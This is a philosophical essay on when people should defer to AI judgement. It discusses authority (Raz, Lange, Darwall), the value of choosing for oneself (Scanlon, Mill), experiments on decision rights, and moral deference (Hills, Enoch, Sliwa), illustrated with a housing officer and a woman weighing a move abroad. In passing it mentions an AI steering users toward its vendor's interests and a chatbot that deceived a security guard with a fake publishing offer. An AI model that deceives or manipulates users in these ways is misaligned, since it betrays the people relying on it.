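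Raz allowed people to reject a mistake so clear that they can see it without deliberating, but he thought they should not look for subtler ones. Quigley replies that many mistakes fall between obvious and invisible, and calls these "suspicious". Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised most of the public not to wear masks, but also wanted to keep masks for medical staff. People with no medical training could see that the two positions fitted together badly. A housing officer might notice something similar if the AI refused a family on the ground that nobody in it was ill, but its own summary of the file mentioned dialysis.

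Quigley's alternative is a habit of obedience, which works like a commuter's habit of taking the same route every morning without thinking. If she sees roadworks ahead, she considers what to do. Similarly, once something interrupts the habit of obedience, a person can consider any reason for or against obeying. She may still defer if she finds that she knows too little to do better. This takes some extra thought in suspicious cases, which Quigley considers a small drawback.

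This seems to me a better description of sensible reliance on an AI than strict pre-emption, but it depends on the user being able to notice when something is wrong. Roadworks are hard to miss, but the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments sounded as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Lange points out that AI systems generally don't show the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, that help people notice a failing expert. A very reliable AI raises a further difficulty, because most of its user's suspicions will be false alarms. After enough of them she will reasonably learn to ignore her suspicions, and then her habit will hardly differ from pre-emption.

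### Weighing a verdict instead of replacing one's reasons

Lange offers the fullest alternative written with AI in mind. On his "total evidence" view, the output of a proven AI is a contributory reason, meaning that the user adds it to her other reasons and gives it great weight, but doesn't let it replace them. He thinks that pre-emption is riskier with AI than with human experts. Besides the danger that users will think the system infallible, he worries that AI can shape what people see so thoroughly that they have no outside view from which to notice its faults. And a system that returns a verdict without reasons leaves its user with nothing in place of the reasons she gave up. (This describes a program that scores X-rays better than it describes a chatbot, which will produce reasons whenever someone asks, though they may not be what led to its answer.)

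Lange's user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders deference in any of four cases. The question may fall outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable, as when a council uses a system tested on single applicants to assess families of seven. There may be evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors. Another judge of similar reliability, human or AI, may disagree. Or the user may have a reason that the AI plausibly didn't consider, like the steep staircase missing from its summary of a claim.

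The numerical example suggests that weighing the AI's judgement against one's own differs less from simply following the AI than the names imply. If a person knows only that she is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, and she weighs both fairly, she will side with the AI in every disagreement. But weighing changes how sure she should be. When the two agree, there is a 95% chance that they are right, but when they disagree, the AI has only a 79% chance. Someone who simply replaced her judgement with the AI's would be 90% sure every time. So even if an officer always ends up following the AI, recording her own verdict is still useful, because the disagreements show which families deserve a home visit. This is much less useful with an AI that is right 99% of the time, since it is also right in about 98% of the disagreements.

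Lange's four grounds also apply less often as the AI improves. It proves itself in more fields, and its recurring errors become rarer. Before long no human judge is comparably reliable. Another AI might be, but two systems that learned from similar material may share the same mistakes. The fourth ground seems to hold up better, because a person will always know things about her own life that the AI doesn't. But Lange suggests that she could tell the AI what it missed and ask again, and then the AI will have considered it. The fourth ground would then cover only what she can't put into words or doesn't want to reveal. The woman may have felt uneasy with her future manager and be unable to say why. A mother may not have told the council that she is afraid of her partner. Such cases will be a small share of the total, but they include some of the most important ones.

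The one real difference left is that somebody has to keep watching for the four grounds for overriding the AI. Lange counts this as an advantage, because it keeps human experts in practice and gives a reason for human control that doesn't depend on moral or political values. I doubt that it does either very well when the AI is nearly always right. A doctor who finds grounds for an override once in several hundred scans gets little practice at overriding. If we want her to keep her skill, she will have to read scans that the AI could have read without her, and we will have to pay for that. As for control, the AI's reliability does need continued checking, since patients change and companies replace their models, but a hospital can do this by having experts review a sample of cases, without giving a doctor the power to overrule the AI in every case.

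Lange thinks few current systems meet his conditions for deference, though some medical imaging programs come close. His account implies that people should be quite cautious about deferring to the others. It gives less guidance about a future in which many systems qualify.

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, reaches a similar view from self-interest. If you can get all the benefit of your doctor's advice by giving it great weight, you have no reason to give up the option of acting on your own judgement. His example is patients with serious illnesses who read the latest research because their usual doctor is a generalist who can't keep up with it. They should probably take the doctor's advice in most disagreements, but they can do so without giving up that option.

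Himma allows that a person might reasonably let a directive replace her judgement if she knew that its source was infallible about her interests and always sincere, or if she knew that she was hopeless at judging them herself. In less extreme cases, the source may still be so much better than she is that second-guessing it would harm her. As AI improves, that gap widens and these exceptions become the normal case. A person who can override the AI gets its full accuracy if she never does so, but may get less if she overrides it as people ordinarily would. Sincerity is a separate condition, because an AI could judge its users' interests perfectly and still steer them towards what is good for the company that sells it.

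### Knowing that the AI is better

So far we have assumed that the follower knows how good the AI is. Raz thought that an authority must be knowable to the people under it, because people who can't form trustworthy beliefs about who has authority can only obey rightly by luck. He thought the amount of inquiry needed depends on the importance of the matter. An AI's good reputation might therefore be enough for a question about a train ticket, but a council should run a proper trial before letting an AI decide who gets a home.

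Placani doubts that people can usually meet this condition, partly because believing something is different from accepting it. Someone may believe that a tall ladder is steady but not accept that it is until they have checked, because so much depends on it. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not evidence that it is. This matters little for the woman's tax question, because she wants to know whether acting on the AI's advice is sensible, not whether the AI is a legitimate authority. It would matter if someone claimed that she was obliged to obey.

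Placani's other two doubts are more troubling for advice about how to live. Raz's conditions require people to judge whether it's better to decide correctly or to decide for themselves, and they may be unable to rank the two. It's also sometimes unclear what a correct decision would be, and then they can't tell whether the authority has helped. Both problems arise when the woman moves on from asking about tax to asking whether she should go.

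People can know that a judge is better than they are, even if they can't judge as well themselves. Someone who can't forecast the weather can still notice that the forecaster is usually right. People can also rely on others to check, as passengers rely on whoever licenses pilots. This works where the truth eventually becomes known independently of anyone's opinion, as when a biopsy shows whether an AI was right about a shadow on a scan.

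Many of the judgements people ask AI to make can't be checked that way. The council can count the refused families who end up sleeping in cars, but it never sees how they would have fared in the flats that went to others. The woman will live only one of her two possible lives. If testers can only compare the AI's answers with those of human experts, they will mark it wrong whenever it is right and the experts are wrong, so they can't show that it is better. Raz's argument therefore gives much firmer support for following a system that reads scans than for following one that advises on careers, even if the second is just as good.

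### Being wiser gives no right to command

Another objection to Raz would stand even if everyone knew that the AI was the better judge. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the prospect of complying better with one's reasons is the wrong kind of reason for authority. If a person has genuine authority over me, I am accountable for doing what she tells me.

*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) explains the central example in this dispute, in which Darwall imagines that he would save for retirement more wisely if he simply followed a financial expert's directives. Following them might be sensible, and the case seems to satisfy Raz's normal justification thesis, but the expert has no right to his obedience and he has no duty to obey her.

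Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agreed that the expert has no practical authority, but denied that this was a counterexample. She has epistemic authority, meaning that Darwall should believe what she tells him about pension funds. Once he believes it, she no longer knows better than he does which fund to choose, so the thesis isn't satisfied. McBride adds that for Raz an expert's superior knowledge is not enough unless the other person can know of it.

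This reply seems to settle the case of an AI adviser. The woman should probably believe what the AI tells her about tax and would be foolish to ignore it, but she wouldn't wrong the AI by ignoring it, and she can stop asking whenever she likes. Owens argues in *What Is the Problem with Authority* that Raz identified an important issue but missed a narrower one about obedience, which arises because a command demands compliance. Advice from a chatbot mostly avoids that problem, because the user is free to disregard it.

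According to Himma, I can be justified in accepting someone as an authority without her having a right to rule me. In *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right* (2026), he argues that people have practical authority only within a system of norms that confers it, and only if those under them treat their claim to it as plausible. The paper is about authority as it exists in fact, whether or not it is morally justified. A referee's decisions bind the players because the league's rules make them binding, so a spectator with better eyesight still can't award a penalty.

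Raz's argument still explains why it is often reasonable to follow a better judge, and Darwall and Himma don't deny that it is. Their objection matters when someone wants to turn good advice into an order. A family whose housing claim the council refuses may have good reason to think the AI judges such claims better than any officer. But if the family has a duty to accept the refusal, that duty comes from the council's right to allocate its homes and to use an AI to do so, not from the AI's accuracy. Whether the council has that right is a question about rule by experts.

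## What is lost when a choice is no longer one's own

Comparing how often people and AI systems are right leaves out what a person gains from deciding for themselves, whether or not they decide correctly. Raz's independence condition allows for such gains by exempting from authority the decisions that matter more to make oneself than to get right. To apply the condition to a decision about a job abroad, we need to know what deciding for oneself is worth and why.

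### Three reasons to want a choice

In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked why people often want what happens to depend on their choices. He gave three reasons, which can overlap.

Choosing has instrumental value when it helps people get what they want. A diner usually does well to pick his own dish, because his reaction to the menu is a good guide to what he will enjoy. If he is drunk or has never eaten the cuisine, he might do better to let a friend order. The instrumental value of a choice depends on how well the person would choose and on who else could choose for him.

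Choosing has demonstrative value when the result shows something about the person who chose. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would pick something she liked better, because the present should show that he remembers her tastes and is willing to spend time on it. He also wants to choose his own furniture, though a decorator might do it better, and he feels this more strongly about which career to follow, where to work and how to live. The woman with the job offer is deciding all three at once.

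A choice has symbolic value when not having it would mark a person as less competent than others. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even if he ends up with a worse meal, to avoid showing his companions how little he knows about food.

People can also have these kinds of reasons for not choosing. Scanlon might prefer not to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, because he wouldn't want the outcome to show how he balances merit against loyalty. A housing officer with a cousin on the waiting list might be glad to leave the cousin's file to the AI.

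### What a perfect adviser would take away

Suppose the woman's AI could always tell which option would serve her values better over the years. Choosing for herself would then have no instrumental value and might do harm, since she could only match the AI or do worse.

Even if an AI chose better than we do, choosing for ourselves would still have demonstrative value, because our choices show other people what we care about. If an AI chose Scanlon's anniversary present for his wife, she might like it more, but she would learn nothing from it about his attention to her. Similarly, if a woman is deciding whether to leave her father, he will probably care how she decides as well as what she decides. If she leaves after weeks of thought, he knows that he mattered a lot to her decision and that something else mattered more. If she leaves because an AI recommended it, he learns only that she trusts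 the AI.

An AI's recommendation does partly reflect her if the AI worked from her values. If she puts her career slightly ahead of living near her father, the recommendation can express that as well as her own choice would. For many decisions, a result that matches one's priorities is enough. But Scanlon also wanted his present to show the time he had spent on it, and having an AI make the right decision for her doesn't mean she has spent time on it.

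Symbolic value depends more on other people than on the adviser. A council that made its tenants, but not homeowners, follow an AI's household budget would insult the tenants even if every budget was sound. If everyone consults an AI about jobs, the woman loses no standing by doing so too. Scanlon makes a similar point that laws restricting people's choices for their own good are easier to justify when most people tend to make the mistake in question, because the law then treats no group as inferior. In a town where everyone follows the AI, the woman may even look foolish for insisting on thinking for herself.

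The loss varies a great deal from one decision to another, and people disagree about its size even for the same one. Scanlon thinks he loses almost nothing when a law makes him wear a seat belt, while other drivers resent the law.

### Judgement grows with use

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should decide for themselves because they exercise judgement only when they make choices, and their mental and moral powers, like their muscles, improve only with use. He wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no ability except the "ape-like one of imitation".

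Mill gave three reasons not to follow custom blindly. Custom may rest on experience that was too narrow or that people misunderstood. It may suit most people but not a particular person. And even when a custom is sound and suits a person, following it merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop their abilities. A perfect adviser that knew the person well would avoid the first two problems but not the third.

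A person who lets an AI decide for her may lose her own judgement, and how much this matters depends on why she needs it. If she needs it only to decide well, and the AI always decides well, she can give it up, much as many people have given up long division. She would still need it to notice an imperfect AI's mistakes, but that objection depends on the AI making errors. Mill valued judgement for more than the decisions it leads to. He granted that a person might stay on a good path without using any judgement of his own, but asked what his worth as a human being would then be. He imagined machines in human form that built houses, fought battles, tried legal cases and even said prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his own day for them.

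Mill's argument will mostly persuade people who already think that how a person lives matters apart from the results. Someone who would be happy with good guidance can say she doesn't share his ideal. But to say so, she has to judge what kind of life she wants, which takes the same ability she proposes to stop using.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) raise a similar concern about AI tools in medicine, finance and education in *Autonomy by Design*. They divide autonomy in a skilled field into competence (the ability to make informed judgements) and the capacity to form one's own values about the work. These probably need different remedies. A doctor could keep up her competence by practising on old scans. It is much harder to see how she could practise forming a view about when a treatment isn't worth the pain, except with real patients. The woman has the same difficulty, because she can't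 rehearse emigrating.

### Authorship and achievement

Deciding for oneself might also matter because it makes a person's life their own. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz described an autonomous person as part author of his own life, unlike someone who drifts through life without ever using his capacity to choose. He wrote "part" because nobody controls everything that shapes a life. Parents, luck and the economy settle much of it. A woman who lets an AI choose her pension fund gives up very little authorship.

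One of Raz's examples suggests when the loss becomes serious. A man falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life with enough to eat. He can choose whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear, but he has nothing important to decide. An AI that made all the woman's large decisions and left her the small ones would put her in a similar position, although she could take the large ones back. On this view, each delegation may matter little, and the loss comes from the pattern. That makes the loss easy to miss, since most of the chatbot users Cheng and colleagues studied misjudged what they most often asked the AI to do.

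John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021) that an achievement requires a person's own contribution, so if machines do the difficult part of the work, the result may be excellent and yet nobody has achieved it. They treat this "achievement gap" as the reverse of the better-known responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame.

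The woman would lose little achievement by letting an AI choose for her, because she would still have to work to succeed in the new job. The housing officer would lose more, since judging files is her work. Chess players still achieve things although computers have beaten the best of them for decades, so achievement doesn't require being better than the machine. But chess players can play without the computer because little except the game depends on who wins. If an officer insisted on deciding files for the sake of achievement, and decided them worse than the AI, some families would go without a home as a result. The council should take her loss into account and perhaps find her other demanding work, but it would be a poor reason to keep a worse judge.

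### What people will pay to decide

Philosophers can argue that deciding is valuable in itself, but perhaps most people just want good results. Economists have tested this by letting people earn more by giving up a decision.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked participants to estimate their own chance of answering certain quiz questions correctly and a partner's chance of answering others. Participants then chose whether to bet on themselves or on the partner. Given these estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets. Overconfidence can't explain the difference, because the 56.4% figure is based on participants' own estimates.

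In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied a choice of project that affected two people's earnings. They found the point at which each participant was just willing to let a partner decide. Later, participants valued two gambles with the same odds and payoffs as keeping the decision and giving it up. Someone who cared only about money would value the two equally. A large majority valued the decision beyond its financial benefit, so they had required a better gamble to give it up.

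In both of these experiments the alternative decision-maker was a person, but *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used an algorithm. Its 50 participants repeatedly picked one of two coloured shapes, and could win £10 in some rounds and lose £10 in others. No rule connected the shapes with the money, so participants could only guess and were right half the time. In the second part of the experiment, they saw an algorithm's success rate and fee before each choice and could let it choose for them.

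Letting the algorithm choose would have paid better in half the rounds, but participants delegated in only 29%. They kept the decision almost half the time when delegating was the better option, and delegated only 5% of the time when it was the worse one. In the rounds where they could win money, the average participant was equally likely to delegate or not when delegating was worth £8.15, compared with £5 for guessing. A free algorithm would have had to be right about four times in five for the average participant to be as likely to use it as to guess. Participants slightly overestimated their own accuracy, but allowing for this reduced the average premium they placed on keeping the decision only from £3.15 to £2.50.

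Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues believe that participants knew what control was costing them, but the evidence for this is weak. On average, participants accurately estimated how well they had delegated. However, a participant could know that she had delegated correctly in about three quarters of the rounds without noticing that nearly all her mistakes were of the same kind.

In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) ran a larger online test with 1,422 people. They adjusted two lotteries until a participant had no preference between them, so she had nothing to gain by choosing well, and then measured what she would pay to choose herself instead of having another person choose for her. A majority, 53.8%, would pay something, 14% of the lottery's value on average, but 27.1% would pay to have the other person choose. When a coin toss replaced the other person in a further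 experiment, the average premium fell by half. Part of what people dislike about losing a choice seems to be that another person makes it.

People who keep decisions to themselves because they want independence from others might mind delegating to an AI less than to a human. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants delegated more readily to an AI than to a human. They made too little use of both, even after learning that the agents performed better. The evidence about motives is mixed, however. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), participants in France and Japan valued keeping control, but the only significant motive was self-reliance, not power or independence from others. A person with that motive would have as much reason to refuse an AI as a human.

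These experiments show that many people will pay to decide for themselves. Whether that makes deciding valuable depends on what we think is good for people. If it is good for people to get what they want, control benefits those who want it, as a window seat does. In an earlier version of the quiz study, Owens and colleagues (2012) say that losing money through a preference for control doesn't clearly reduce welfare, whereas losing it through mistaken beliefs does. But the same reasoning implies that deciding is bad for the 27% who would pay to avoid it, which Mill would deny.

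The tasks are also very different from deciding whether to emigrate. Someone who picks between meaningless shapes, or between two lotteries she likes equally, reveals almost nothing about herself, so these experiments can't measure the demonstrative value that matters most for the woman. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may have come to enjoy choosing because it usually brings better results in ordinary life. If so, the wish to choose would mislead people once they had a perfect adviser. Scanlon doesn't base his case on individual tastes. He says that in arguments about institutions we rely on a rough common standard of which choices matter, such as what to wear and whom to live with, even though some people care less about them.

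People pay to keep decisions about coloured shapes but readily ask chatbots what to do with their lives. This is probably because the economists asked participants to give up the decision itself, while chatbot users ask for advice and still make the decision. People seem to care more about having the right to decide than about using it. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* often favoured a similar division, with AI doing large parts of a task while people stayed involved or kept the final decision. But a person with the final decision may still exercise little judgement, like the housing officer with three minutes for each file.

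### When a choice is a burden

Having more to decide can also make people worse off. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described several ways in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982). Choosing takes time and information. It makes people responsible for outcomes that would otherwise have been nobody's fault, and exposes them to pressure from others who want a different choice. An AI could relieve the woman of much of this, and she might be glad to be able to tell her father that the AI had recommended the move.

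David Velleman argued in *Against the Right to Die* (1992) that merely having an option can harm a person who never takes it. Someone invited to dinner can accept or refuse, but can no longer stay at home without having refused. Velleman worried that patients with a right to euthanasia would similarly lose the chance to go on living without having to justify it.

His argument also applies to the option of asking an AI. The woman can lose something because an AI adviser is available, even if she never consults it. Before good AI advisers existed, she made decisions about her own life by default, and nobody asked why. Once they exist, she may have to defend deciding for herself. Her father may ask why she didn't check with one, and if the move fails, her friends may think her careless.

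### Choice engines

In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped run the experiment with shapes, argues for AI that helps people choose. People often buy a car, for example, without working out what they will spend on fuel, because they lack information or give too little weight to their own future. A "choice engine" could steer each buyer towards a car that suits her. Unlike a rule for everyone, it could treat a daily commuter differently from someone who drives twice a month. Buyers would remain free to ignore it.

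This case is strong for cars and fridges, because most buyers want a good one and don't mind how they come to own it. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, objects that someone other than the user would have to control such an engine. A health agency may put a warning on sugary drinks, but few people would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked. He adds that personal steering is hard to criticise in public, because people who are each steered differently have nothing in common to discuss, unlike residents of a town who all see the same warning.

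These two objections apply only if the engine serves someone else, so a woman who owned and controlled her own could set them aside. She would find it harder to dismiss a point Koralus takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. An AI that helped with most of her decisions would gradually shape the standards she used to judge its help.

An engine can identify a person's wants better than she can only if she already has them. It might learn them from her past choices or from her description. *Should I State or Should I Show* (2026) covers both methods. Its 296 participants chose between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI, then picked either an AI working from their choices or one working from their instructions to choose for them in new pairs of lotteries. With either method, there must be a preference for the AI to learn,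 and the woman may not yet have one about living abroad.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change what a person values in ways she can't foresee. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend two years abroad or at home near her father. Going abroad would make her prize her independence, while staying would make her prize being near him. An AI could correctly predict that she would be glad of either choice, but this wouldn't help her decide. If one life would be plainly worse by both standards, for instance because she would be ill and alone, the forecast would settle the matter. Otherwise, even a perfect forecaster can't find the right answer for her, because the answer depends partly on what she decides to care about.

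### Whether choosing to follow is still choosing

The woman could reply that she has lost nothing, since she chose to follow the AI and could have ignored its advice, just as she could ignore a doctor's. Scanlon recognises that people may value "the choice whether to have the choice". Making her decide unaided would take that choice away from her.

Ji draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between ways of making big decisions, the kind that change a person's life and are hard to reverse. A person opts when she faces such a decision as her own, aware of the life she is turning down. She drifts when she commits herself to a new life by small steps without noticing. She converts when something pushes her into a new outlook and overrides her agency. The distinction concerns how she enters the new life, so she might drift into a happy one or opt for a painful one. On Ji's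 account, AI creates an illusion of opting when a person accepts a recommendation and appears to have made a decision, although the system had already framed one path as the sensible one.

Ji's examples don't establish this for good advisers. In one, a faulty chatbot deceived a security guard in Guangdong, China, by promising him a publishing contract for his poems and sending him to a meeting that never took place. In the other, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, but AI then takes over much of the simpler coding work. Students misjudged the labour market before AI too. The woman who asked first about spelling, then about her salary and finally about emigrating is a better example, because the AI may have been right every time. She chose to ask each question, but she drifted into following the AI's answers without ever considering whether she wanted it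 to decide where she lived.

Opting is also a demanding standard, since many people ended up in their careers because a relative knew of a vacancy. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets always shape what people hope for, but thinks the particular danger of AI is that it can turn a vague hope into a definite plan before the person has had time to test it. Ji's first remedy is for an AI to make clear what it can't know. It could estimate the woman's salary abroad, for example, but should add that it can't tell her what living there would come to mean to her. Ji also wants institutions to help people return to paths they abandoned on an AI's advice. If the woman's employer held her old job open for a year, that might help her more than a better forecast would.

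Koralus describes the danger as agency without autonomy, because the woman could act very effectively on priorities that came from the system. He calls this "autocomplete for life". He doesn't recommend refusing AI, since people who decide everything unaided may cope so badly with a complicated world that they lose faith in their ability to act. He wants AI that questions people as Socrates did and leaves the conclusions to them. Users may not want this, since the people who rated answers for Cheng and colleagues at first preferred the more directive ones. Whoever designs the questions would also have some influence over the conclusions, so Koralus opposes central control of such systems.

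A person who chooses to follow an AI's judgement is responsible for the result, but on Scanlon's theory her choice justifies that result only if she was in a good enough position when she made it. He contrasts this with the common view that people who choose an outcome give up their right to complain about it. In a later essay, *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, he describes someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on terms there is no time to read. That person chose to click, but it would be a stretch to say they chose the terms.

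According to Scanlon, people who regard a past decision as their own can sensibly ask why they made it and whether their reasons still seem good enough. If the woman asks herself this after a hard first year, the only reason she can examine is that the AI advised her to go.

Much therefore depends on when she turned to the AI. If she had visited the city, talked to her father, and still couldn't choose after a month, she would lose hardly anything by letting the AI pick. She would already know the case for each life, and a coin toss would do nearly as well. If she asked the AI on the day the offer arrived, she might get the same answer, but she would miss what she would have worked out in that month.

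## Following an AI on questions of right and wrong

The woman's decision about the job abroad is partly a moral one, because her father would have to manage without her. Suppose the AI tells her to declare the rent from her flat in both countries, and she does so. Nobody would mind that she can't explain the tax rules. Suppose it also tells her that leaving her father would be wrong, and she turns down the job only because the AI said so. Many people would find this odd, even if they agreed with the AI.

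Philosophers use the term "pure moral deference" for accepting that an act is right or wrong solely on another's word. Relying on someone for facts that bear on a moral question is different. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) gives the example of a person wondering whether it is acceptable to eat meat. She may take a friend's word that animals can suffer, and she may listen to the friend's arguments and weigh them. Her deference seems odd only if her sole reason for believing that eating meat is wrong is that the friend said so. Sarah McGrath discusses this problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). If the friend is reliable, the person could gain moral knowledge by trusting her, and it is hard to see what could be wrong with that.

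People who refuse to defer on moral questions usually think it is important to make the judgement themselves. They could instead argue that there is no moral knowledge to gain, but as Hills points out, someone who believed that ought to stop making moral judgements altogether.

### Understanding why an act is wrong

Hills's own explanation is that people should understand why an act is right or wrong. On her account, this understanding is a set of abilities. A person who has it can follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion in similar cases that nobody has explained to her. These abilities come mostly from practice. Suppose an AI tells a housing officer that it would be unfair to penalise a family for refusing a flat far from their son's special school. She now knows what to do about that family, but if she doesn't see why the penalty would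 be unfair, she won't know what to do about the next family, who refused a flat because they disliked the neighbours.

Understanding also affects how much credit a person deserves. Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the first acts with moral worth. Hills adds a third person, who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but she thinks his action also lacks moral worth because he isn't responding to what makes it right.

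Hills also describes the view of the philosopher Robert Hopkins, who accepts that someone could gain moral knowledge from another person's word. He thinks people are still morally required not to rely on it, because nobody has a right to a moral belief without being aware of the reasons for it. On this view, even if the AI were never wrong, the woman shouldn't believe that leaving her father is wrong merely because that was its answer.

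Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, is more concerned with character. A man who gives to the poor because someone he trusts told him to may do the right thing but feel no wish to help, and his new belief that he should give may have little connection with his other beliefs. Howell thinks virtue requires a person's feelings, beliefs and actions to fit together. Hills replies that they could come to fit together later, so trusting someone could be the first step towards virtue.

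These views are less strict in practice than they sound. Howell accepts that when finding out for oneself would be very burdensome, one should perhaps almost always defer, although it would have been better to learn the same thing without deferring. Hills compares moral judgement with drinking. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't imitate him by having a glass. Similarly, people who judge badly may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

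### Gambling with other people's interests

When someone insists on making her own moral judgement and gets it wrong, other people usually suffer for it. In *Moral Deference*, published in 2014 as *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. If a moral expert is less likely to be mistaken than they are, deferring to the expert can be admirable and sometimes obligatory.

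Suppose a housing officer handles 200 claims a year that depend on a moral judgement, such as whether a family that has waited six years should be housed before one with a sick baby. Suppose also that these questions have right answers, and that she finds them 80% of the time and an AI 95% of the time. Deciding for herself may help her understand fairness better and act for the right reasons, but she would treat 40 families a year unfairly, compared with 10 if she followed the AI.

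This seems to me the best argument for moral deference, and Hills partly concedes it in the comparison with wine. The value of moral understanding gives people a good reason to become better judges, but a much weaker reason to act on their own worse judgement while somebody else bears the risk. However, the argument depends on the officer knowing that the AI is better at moral questions, and she may have no way to find out.

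Enoch also tries to explain why deference still seems suspicious. He attributes this to the emotions that accompany moral judgements, which concern particular people and acts. We want a man to help a sick child because he cares about her. If he helps only because an expert told him it was right, he may care about doing whatever is right without caring much about the child. Enoch adds that people feel a similar unease about any opaque moral evidence, meaning evidence that an act is wrong that doesn't show why. An AI's verdict, given without reasons, would be evidence of this kind.

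### Asking a friend for advice

Sliwa (*In defense of moral testimony*, 2012) denies that relying on moral advice needs any special explanation. People take moral advice all the time. In one of her examples, an engaged couple want to ask the groom's parents for more money than the bride's because they are richer, but aren't sure this is fair. They ask a friend and accept her answer. This may be reasonable, since the couple would benefit from thinking it fair and the friend wouldn't. Some people are also better at noticing particular kinds of wrong. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which doctors learn by seeing many of them. Sreenivasan (*A Plea for Moral Deference*, 2015) also takes everyday advice as a sign that deference can be justified.

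Hills distinguishes advice, which a person weighs for herself, from testimony, which she simply believes. Sliwa replies that people often want advice so that they can stop deliberating. For example, if a friend tells a couple that their plan would be unfair and they keep deliberating, self-interest may lead them to reject the friend's judgement.

Sliwa thinks something other than deference is at fault in the cases that make moral deference look bad. A man who sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his suit is appallingly ignorant, but given his ignorance, he is right to phone. A person who decides whether eating meat is wrong by asking one friend is unwise because thoughtful people disagree on the question, and another friend might have told her the opposite. It would be just as unwise to settle a dispute over whether a painting is a real Monet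 by asking one of the disagreeing experts. A third person always asks her mother about hard moral decisions so that she can blame her mother if they go wrong.

Another example in the paper is closer to what worries people about AI. Maria has no confidence in herself and decides one day to leave all her moral decisions to her husband. Sliwa says that this compromises Maria's autonomy and that Maria seems to have given up as an agent, but adds that it would be equally troubling if Maria deferred to him about her clothes and meals. So someone who defends moral deference can accept the woman asking an AI whether it would be wrong to leave her father, but still object if she asks it everything.

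### Recognising a moral expert

People can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but McGrath points out, in a passage that Sliwa quotes, that they have no similar check on moral judgement. They can only check whether someone answers hard moral questions correctly by answering those questions themselves.

Sliwa replies that this can't be a reason to prefer one's own judgement, because nobody can independently check their own judgement either. We also trust what other people say they saw, although we can test their eyesight only by using our own. The couple need only a reason to think their friend is reliable on this question, such as having seen her judge similar cases well, rather than proof that she is a moral expert in general.

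This reply works better for a friend than for an AI that is supposed to judge much better than anyone. The couple and their friend probably agree about most things, and her advantage is that she has no stake in the wedding. Such an AI would sometimes contradict nearly everyone. Suppose it told a council that distant future residents had a stronger claim to the council's money than anyone on the waiting list. It might be right, or its training might have gone wrong, and its good answers to easier questions wouldn't show which. The council could ask for its reasons, but if councillors found those reasons convincing, they would no longer be deferring to the AI.

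*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues instead that moral deference seems suspicious because it is usually strange to defer to someone who is no better placed to judge. An AI that really was better placed wouldn't be a peer, so if this explanation is right, much of the oddness of following it ought to disappear once people knew that it was better placed.

### What the AI would be right about

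Whether an AI could be a better moral judge than people depends partly on what moral judgements are about. Moral realists think there are objective moral facts, just as there are facts about geography. If they are right, an AI could in principle track those facts better than people do. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) raises a problem for realists. According to a passage that Sliwa quotes, we readily defer to people who are better placed to discover deep facts about the physical world. If there are deep moral facts too, some people should be better placed to discover those, and deferring to them should seem no stranger. It does seem stranger, so realists need to explain why.

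The debate about moral deference offers different explanations for why it seems odd to rely on someone else's moral judgement, and the choice between them affects what people should expect of AI. If people hesitate only because they can't tell who the experts are, deferring to an AI should seem less odd as it earns their trust. If they hesitate because they value understanding, it should still seem odd, since a person could believe a moral fact on the AI's word without seeing why it was true.

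Morality might instead depend on human attitudes. On the simplest version of this view, calling an act wrong only expresses disapproval of it, so the AI would have nothing to be right about and the woman would have no reason to adopt its disapproval. Sliwa finds this view implausible because it can't account for moral disagreement, since two people who merely express different feelings aren't contradicting each other. More sophisticated versions allow for moral truth, and Hills notes that their supporters then find it as hard as realists do to explain why one person can't learn it from another.

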